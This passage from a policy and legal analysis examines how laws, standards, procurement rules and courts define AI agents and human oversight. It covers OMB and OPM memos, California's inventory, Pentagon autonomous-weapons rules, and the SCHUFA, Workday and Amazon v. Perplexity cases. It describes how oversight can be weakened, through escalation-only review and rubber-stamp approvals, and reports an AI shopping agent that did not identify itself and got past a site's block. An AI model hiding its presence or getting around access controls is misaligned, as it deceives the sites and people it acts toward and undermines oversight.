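A single level can also hide who decides when a person gets involved. Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from an *escalation*, where the agent pauses when it judges that it should not continue alone. A vendor could describe either as human approval. But with escalation the person sees only the cases the agent passes on, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not pass on its mistakes. It is also much easier for an auditor to check whether a checkpoint exists, because it applies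 regardless of what the agent produces.

IMDA has four degrees of human involvement instead of five, with no separate consultant role. When the human and agent "collaborate", the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment. When the agent operates and the human approves, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A customer who raises that amount from zero to $500 has moved the agent towards the more autonomous category without changing the software. If a law attached duties to that category, customers would have a reason to set the limit just low enough to avoid them.

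### Is autonomy a scale?

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a scale but keep it separate from *agency*, which depends on the tools an agent can use. Safin and Balta add a five-level scale for agency:

1. The agent only reasons about material it has been given.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a sandbox.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts.
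5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or official filings.

On these two scales, the payment team's agent has more agency and less autonomy than the canteen team's. The canteen can restore yesterday's menu in a minute, but a faulty release of the payment system may send out money that the company never recovers. Human approval makes such a mistake less likely but no easier to reverse. Safin and Balta conclude that organisations should set agency and autonomy together, because an agent that works with less human correction needs tighter limits on what it can do. They present this as a qualitative guide, with no formula for how much agency a given level of autonomy allows.

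Osmond and Jego attribute autonomy to a product's architecture, meaning the loop and tools around its model. They have a good practical objection to autonomy scales. If regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the top levels, agents just below get a de facto safe harbour, even though they have the loop and the tools. To qualify, a vendor would only have to place its product one level lower.

The paper's own proposed definition has the same problem. It covers systems that act "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and how much intervention is minimal is a question of degree. The paper also criticises NIST for treating autonomy as a sliding scale, but this criticism is of NIST's 2023 risk management framework. NIST's January 2026 description, which refers to a model, scaffolding and tools, is much closer to what the paper calls for.

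An architectural test is a good way to decide whether a product is an agent, because an engineer can look for the loop and the tools. But it gives the same result for the canteen menu and the payment system. To decide which needs more safeguards, a regulator has to know what each agent can change and when a person must approve the change, so the two-dimensional approach is more useful for assigning duties.

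### European standards without an agent category

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force in the EU by becoming a *harmonised standard*. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that support a law. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method meets those requirements.

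CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which examined the drafts as they stood in January 2026, found that none uses "agent" as a category, though they do cover features that agents have. The draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks. The draft on cybersecurity flags open-ended code execution as a risk. It also covers where in a system to enforce limits on access. The paper favours enforcing them outside the generative model, so that the agent cannot exceed its permissions even if the model's output calls for it.

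A provider of a high-risk agent may therefore have to do more than a provider of a high-risk ranking program, although no definition of an agent separates the two. But these standards only help providers meet the high-risk requirements, which usually don't apply to an agent that runs a shop or deploys code.

In January, only the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation, and most others were confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The Future Society, a policy organisation quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Researchers published more detailed lists of attacks on agents too late for the cybersecurity drafters to use them.

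ISO's vocabulary already has a more limited official status in Europe. CEN approved it without changes in June 2023, and the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), required national standards organisations to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards by that December. This requirement does not apply to firms that sell AI, and it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. If a harmonised standard used ISO's definitions, however, engineers would have to work with a narrow definition of autonomy while applying a law that uses a very broad one.

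### Contracts, safe harbours and committees

Customers can make a voluntary definition binding by contract, without legislation. If an employer's contract requires approval for every action by an "AI agent" as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it, the vendor may owe damages for running even a ranking program without approval. If the contract uses NIST's January wording, the same program is exempt. A vendor that drafts the contract can choose either definition, and the customer may not notice the difference until something goes wrong.

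Legislators can copy a definition into a statute, as California did with some of NIST's wording. They can also create a *safe harbour*, which leaves a named standard optional but protects firms that follow it from some liability. If the standard were easy to meet, a safe harbour for agents would give firms a reason to have their software classed as an agent, when their usual incentive is to avoid that classification.

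The people who write a standard can end up writing part of a law. National standards bodies take part in ISO/IEC's work through technical committees, as do other international organisations, both governmental and non-governmental. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, prepared the vocabulary. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national bodies of 34 countries, according to ISO/IEC. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU, so countries that had no vote on the AI Act can help write its technical standards. A company's employees can contribute through a national body, but the membership lists do not show who proposed a particular phrase.

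Singapore has been more open about companies' help with its framework. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Its new case studies involve PwC, Tencent, Google and Workday, the recruiting software maker that has proposed narrower AI laws in the US. The law firm Rajah & Tann reports in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that it contributed some of the additions. Neither account connects any of these companies to the framework's definition of an agent.

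## Public purchasing and military rules

Government agencies also use AI, so they have to decide which of their own systems carry extra duties. US civilian agencies, California's state agencies and the Pentagon use different tests. In each case, the organisation that wants the software usually also applies the test.

### The federal test for high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI rules for federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as *high-impact* when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to jobs. An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. The agency must also give affected people a timely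 human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI.

M-25-21 has no separate class for agents, but its definition of high-impact AI refers to actions as well as decisions, so it can cover agents. An agent that stops someone's disability payments is high-impact, while one that books meeting rooms is not, even if both work without supervision.

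The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including pre-employment screening and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency official can decide that such a use doesn't meet the definition, but must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB sees the full reasoning only if it asks for it.

Chief AI Officers can also waive an individual requirement if they find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. But M-25-21 also makes these officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, which gives them a reason to grant waivers. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them. The Federation of American Scientists,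 a policy research group, describes this approach as more flexible and agency-driven than the Biden administration's.

OMB's companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), describes high-impact output as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis." If an interview counts for 40% of an applicant's total and an AI score for 30%, the score could be one of several principal bases but not the primary one. M-25-21's wording should prevail because M-25-22 says it is using M-25-21's definition.

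### Who really reads the applications?

M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) explained how to apply it to recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) warns agencies that they may be compromising efficiency and quality by not adopting AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably doesn't need the extra scrutiny.

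OPM determines whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision by looking at what "in fact supplies the justification" for it. If an official independently reviews an applicant's documents and bases the decision on them, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis. The same is true even of software that scores and ranks candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. But if officials simply sign off on what the software recommends, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

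Suppose a federal agency gives the hiring assistant from earlier sections 1,000 applications, and the assistant proposes rejecting 900. An official who spends six minutes reading each of the 900 needs 90 hours. If she instead spends 20 seconds on the assistant's reason for each rejection, she needs five hours. Only reading the applications clearly keeps the assistant out of the high-impact class, but the agency probably bought the assistant to avoid that work.

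Agencies may also lack the staff for such reviews. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Under OPM's test, an agency that drops human review should classify more of its hiring software as high-impact.

OPM also provides model wording for officials who want to rebut the presumption, with a blank for the facts about how the agency reviews the output. An official could describe a review procedure there that nobody follows. OPM expects agencies to reconsider if an audit finds that the controls don't work as documented, but this safeguard depends on someone doing the audit.

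### Federal contract clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, drafted a standard AI clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used a broad statutory definition of an AI system. By June, GSA had rewritten the clause to cover data in large language models, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause in October, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

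The March draft's scope depended on whether a product was an AI system, and the June draft's on whether it involved a language model. Neither scope depended on whether the software takes actions. The June draft would cover both a program that drafts letters and an agent that sends them if they ran on a language model, but it would not cover a fraud-scoring program without one.

M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. To qualify, a product must be widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. The memo covers an agent sold separately, but a vendor might avoid the purchasing rules by building the same agent into a popular office suite. An agency that used the suite to screen applicants could still have to follow M-25-21, because the high-impact test depends on how the agency uses the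 output.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy, including software that only assists a person. The department surveyed 204 agencies for its first list, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

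CalMatters (2025) named two apparent counterexamples. The corrections department scores most prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend, using programs that include COMPAS, which critics have accused of racial bias. The state's employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after software from Thomson Reuters gave claimants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department wouldn't say whether it still used the software.

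Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that he knew only what they reported. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's high-stakes algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though the state had none. Porat suggested that the estimates might refer to systems agencies were still considering.

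For the second list, the California Department of Technology met with agencies that had reported systems and asked how they used them. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) names six systems in use.

| System | Used by | What the output does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections department | Guides the choice of rehabilitation programme |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections department | Excludes people with the top score from a community re-entry programme |
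| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections department | Recommends sanctions, and whether to end a person's parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment department | Scores benefit claims by risk |

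The inventory also includes a system in development that checks cannabis packaging and a discontinued university trial of a chatbot that helped screen job applicants.

California had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The legal definition was the same in both surveys, so closer questioning explains much of the change from zero to six, as the department also says. There is no proof that agencies deliberately hid systems in the first survey, and some may have misread the law. But the law explicitly mentions scores and criminal justice, so the omission of COMPAS is hard to excuse as a borderline judgment.

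Six agencies reported another seven systems in the second survey and then withdrew them, with the department's agreement. Some of their reasons are convincing. The California Science Center had switched off the automated features of its camera system, and the transport department used its two systems for general research. The finance department justified withdrawing its software for analysing bills only by repeating the legal test, so a reader can't tell what the software does with a bill or who relies on the result.

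The department's questions could also encourage agencies to read the law narrowly. It asks whether an output led to an immediate decision or was "more complex" and part of "a more comprehensive review". Software that contributes to a comprehensive review still assists a decision, so it should count under the law. The department doesn't seem to have applied this question strictly, since it listed COMPAS even though the corrections department trains staff never to rely on the score alone.

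KPBS notes that the inventory omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude. SB 1106, the failed bill on agentic AI, would have added agents to the inventory. Under current law, Poppy belongs in the inventory only if employees use it for consequential decisions about people.

### When a drone selects its own target

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own rules for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in the January 2023 edition, classifies a weapon by who selects its targets:

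- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same but lets an operator stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A manufacturer could make one drone in four versions with the same airframe, camera and warhead.

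| How the drone attacks a vehicle | Class | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a truck on the screen and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone finds a truck and waits for the operator to choose it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone chooses a truck and attacks unless the operator cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drone chooses a truck and attacks with no operator watching | Autonomous | Yes |

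For the last two versions, three senior Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons, such as those that intercept missiles fired at crewed ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons must still pass testing and a legal review.

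The directive requires all weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The second version still formally counts as semi-autonomous if an operator approves every truck within two seconds, although she contributes little more than the warehouse manager who approved 200 dismissals in an hour.

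The directive is harder to avoid by changing settings than most of the tests in earlier sections. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. The manufacturer therefore couldn't skip the review by selling the fourth version with its autonomous mode switched off.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" gives the manufacturer more room to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous. If an operator selects three trucks parked at a crossroads, the drone can decide which to hit first and remain semi-autonomous. If she selects "enemy trucks in this valley", the drone has to work out which vehicles belong to the group, so it arguably does the selecting. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the review would say the operator selected them. The definition also depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so the designer's account matters,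 as it does for the SAE driving levels.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. In a February 2026 statement explaining the company's position, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. He accepted that the United States might eventually need such weapons, but considered current AI too unreliable for them.

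The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In its view, the law and military commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits on operations.

The two sides therefore agreed, at least publicly, about a weapon with no human involvement. They could still have disagreed about the third version of the drone, in which an operator watches and can cancel. That version is autonomous under the directive but may not be "fully" autonomous in Amodei's sense, because a person remains in the loop. A contract that banned "autonomous weapons" without defining them would not have settled whether the ban covered it. If Claude only wrote a list of suggested targets for an officer to approve, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and outside both sides' definitions.

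According to OpenAI's published account of its Pentagon agreement, the military may not use the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit may exclude very little, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to choose each target.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its role in defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), the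 majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

These grounds don't settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. The government is reasonably concerned about relying on a supplier that might change its model or raise objections during an operation. But any company that updates its own model could do the same, whether or not it asks for limits in its contract. Anthropic's case is strongest on the remedy, because a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and a security designation goes well beyond that.

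The dispute also coincided with a change in civilian purchasing. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GSA published its March draft after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA had dropped this licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring. More military suppliers may soon face the question. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and form deeper partnerships with AI companies.

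### What a buyer can demand

A buyer can learn much more about a product than a regulator that waits for complaints, as New York City's did. M-25-22 directs agencies to test products before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use their own data and should keep it from the vendor, so the vendor can't tune the product to the test. Contracts must allow regular monitoring, such as every quarter, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time.

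An agency can also require access to logs, which would show whether an agent waited for approval before acting. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version if an update performs badly, and to decide in advance when they would stop using a system. A buyer can stop using a product by letting the contract expire, while a regulator usually needs evidence of a violation before it can force a product off the market.

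Buyers can also limit the effect of a vendor's own terms. GSA's March draft would have taken precedence over a vendor's commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). A vendor that used those terms to rule out a use might have lost that protection. The June draft was more favorable to vendors. It exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

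Agencies might not use these powers to protect the public. If an agent stops a claimant's benefits, the claimant isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it. The agency may want faster decisions as much as the vendor wants the sale, and both benefit if the agency classifies the software as low-impact. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to resist the supplier's request for a limit on autonomous weapons.

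An outside body could check agencies' classifications without taking over their purchasing. California's technology department did some of this checking in its second survey, but interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The department could also compare the survey with the state's software contracts and question agencies that had bought scoring software but reported nothing.

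## Court cases over products described as mere tools

People and companies affected by a product usually have no contract with its vendor, but they can sometimes take the vendor to court. The vendor may reply that it only supplied a tool and that somebody else made the decision. A version of this argument failed for a credit agency, has not ended the lawsuit against a maker of recruiting software, and has so far worked for a browser company. The judges looked at what customers did with the credit agency's output, what job the recruiting software had taken over, and whose computer the browser worked from. None of the results depended on how autonomous the software was in general.

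### SCHUFA's score and the bank's refusal

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

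The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If SCHUFA's account was right, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because the agency only did the automated calculation and the bank, which made the decision, could have an employee sign the refusal.

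In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this account. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, so it met the second condition. For the third condition, a significant effect, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency itself makes an automated decision by producing it.

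The judges also worried that two companies could avoid a duty to explain by splitting a process that would be covered if one company did it all. If scoring were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

As a result, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The prohibition still applies if a loan officer signs off on the decision but nearly always follows the score. Under California's SB 947, by contrast, a manager's approval helps an employer argue that it did not rely "solely" on software.

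Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. SCHUFA does not control whether its score counts as a decision, and refusal rates alone may not reveal whether it does.

Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and each bank refuses 196 of them. At the first bank, 150 of the 200 earn too little to be accepted whatever their score, so the score accounts for the other 46 refusals. At the second bank, 190 earn too little, so the score accounts for only six. Both banks refuse 98% of low scorers, but the first relies on the score far more. The EU judges took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given, so they did not have to say how a court should distinguish between these banks.

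According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a decision on whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that it does, since the German law regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court also weakened the trade secret defence. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. A company that pleads secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

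In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package but separate from the AI Act amendments that became law the following July. The new text would replace the right with a list of cases in which firms may make such decisions. It would also let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. But the proposal kept the words "based solely on automated processing", so it would not by itself reverse the court's view that a score can be a decision.

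### Workday as an employer's agent

In law, an *agent* is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, such as a broker who sells a client's shares, whereas an AI agent is a kind of software. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company Workday is an agent in the legal sense. Workday could be one even if its product were a ranking program that no engineer would call an AI agent.

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers he had applied to, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection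 at 1:50 a.m.

Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies. The court dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. He then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal agency that enforces these laws supported this theory, arguing that a vendor becomes an agent if an employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf (*Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*).

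On 12 July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. The three federal statutes at issue define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. They don't distinguish between delegating this work to people and delegating it to software, and Lin thought that drawing such a distinction could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

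Lin contrasted Workday's product with ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program does not help decide whom to hire. Neither is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, recommends some applicants and rejects others, and does more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

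The hiring assistant from earlier sections also sends emails, but it selects the recipients, so its vendor could be an agent under Lin's test. A harder case is software that follows an employer's written instruction to prefer "strong communicators". The employer chose the criterion, but the software assesses who meets it. That task is not rote, so the vendor would probably be closer to Workday than to the spreadsheet's maker.

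At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly programs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be. The EU judges found the same kind of gap in SCHUFA's argument, where one company made the decision and the other had the information.

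Lin's reasoning is weak on the question of control. In ordinary agency law, an agent works under the control of the person it acts for, but Lin treated the fact that Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control as a reason to hold it liable separately. She had support from earlier appeals court decisions that looked at the function an employer had handed over, including one about a company that administered retirement benefits. But those decisions came from outside the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, so another judge could disagree.

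The ruling was also preliminary. Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, and did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

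In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had objected that its customers use its features in different ways, but Lin considered all the applicants to share the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. The group could be enormous, because Workday said its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In July 2025 Lin confirmed that the group included people whose applications went through HiredScore, an AI product Workday had acquired.

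Workday's advertising helped Mobley. Its website promised to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Judge Lin cited this as support for the claim that employers had delegated screening. A vendor that advertises its product this way will have trouble arguing in court that its customers do the screening.

### Amazon and the shopper in the browser

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, an otherwise ordinary web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves to its store, which would also let Amazon block them. The dispute concerns the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to describe itself. "User agent" is an old engineering term for the browser and has nothing to do with AI. Comet's string did not show when the Assistant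 was at work.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that a Perplexity executive denied the Comet browser was "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it that way. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the browser's identifying string to avoid detection. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

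Amazon also raised practical objections. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) said that Comet did not let customers add products to an existing delivery, and that hiding the agent interfered with how Amazon manages security risks. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon asserts a right to know who is accessing its private servers. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that passwords stay on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing a rival feature, "Buy For Me", which buys from other brands on a customer's behalf.

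The hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the legal dispute came down to who was accessing Amazon's. The Assistant works in a loop:

1. The user asks for a product, and the browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
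4. The browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

Perplexity argued that its own computers never contact Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of accessing the store's website. It also argued that the software had no intent beyond the user's instructions.

Amazon replied that the third step matters most, because Perplexity's servers work out each move. Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, while Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon also relied on Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts. The Ninth Circuit had held Power liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to them.

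In March 2026, a district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered the company to stop. The law firm Cooley's alert *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that a user's consent might not protect an agent's maker. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it around the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

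On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three judges that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. The statute covers only people and organisations, so either the user or Perplexity must have entered Amazon's computers. On the evidence so far, it was the user. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this did not amount to entry.

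Smith added that courts should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, customers who asked the Assistant to buy something could be guilty of helping it. But he limited the decision to the word "access" in these two laws and to the evidence in this case. He left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering, and whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. He also did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when Amazon objects, because that question arises only if Perplexity is the one entering.

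Amazon asked for a rehearing (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026)), and the appeals court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. If the servers did more than the judges believed, Amazon could use the opening that Smith left.

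Amazon has also turned to contract law, which Smith said his decision did not affect. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates terms its customers have accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself either. Whether a shopping agent must identify itself is still unsettled. The hacking laws probably don't require it, but a shop can require it in its terms and enforce those terms against its own customers, though it may be reluctant to do so.

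### Three questions about one product

The word "tool" had little effect on the outcome of these cases. Smith called the Assistant a tool, and Perplexity won. Lin also called Workday's products tools, but Workday still has to defend itself. The outcomes differed because the law in Perplexity's case required the judge to look for someone who entered a computer, while the law in Workday's case required the judge to look for someone who had taken over an employer's work.

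If the hiring assistant also signed in to a job board with the recruiter's account and collected candidates' profiles, a court could ask all three questions about it.

| Question | Useful evidence | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the employer draw strongly on the score? | How often low scorers with good applications get interviews | Recruiters read the applications and often depart from the ranking |
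| Has the employer delegated its work? | Who rejects applicants, and who set the criteria | The software only applies fixed rules that the employer wrote |
| Whose computer enters the job board? | Network logs | The vendor moves the browser from its own servers to the recruiter's laptop |

Adding "the customer makes all decisions" to the contract would change none of the answers, which is an advantage over a test based on intended purpose. But only the first two changes do much for applicants, because with the third the assistant would still collect the same profiles and reject the same people.

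The law firm WSGR concludes from the Perplexity decision that makers of agents should avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. Another firm, Shumaker, concludes that a product's architecture may matter more than whether anyone calls it "agentic". Running the browser on the user's computer means that passwords can stay there and the user can watch, but the vendor can still receive screenshots of the user's account or direct every click.

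### Are these tests clear only after the fact?

Firms object that they cannot plan around tests like these. A vendor can read a compute threshold before it trains a model, but it may learn only after years of litigation whether it is an employer's agent. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, argued that the Perplexity decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The history of the case supports the complaint, since the district judge indicated that the case was close and the appeals court reversed her within five months on nearly the same facts.

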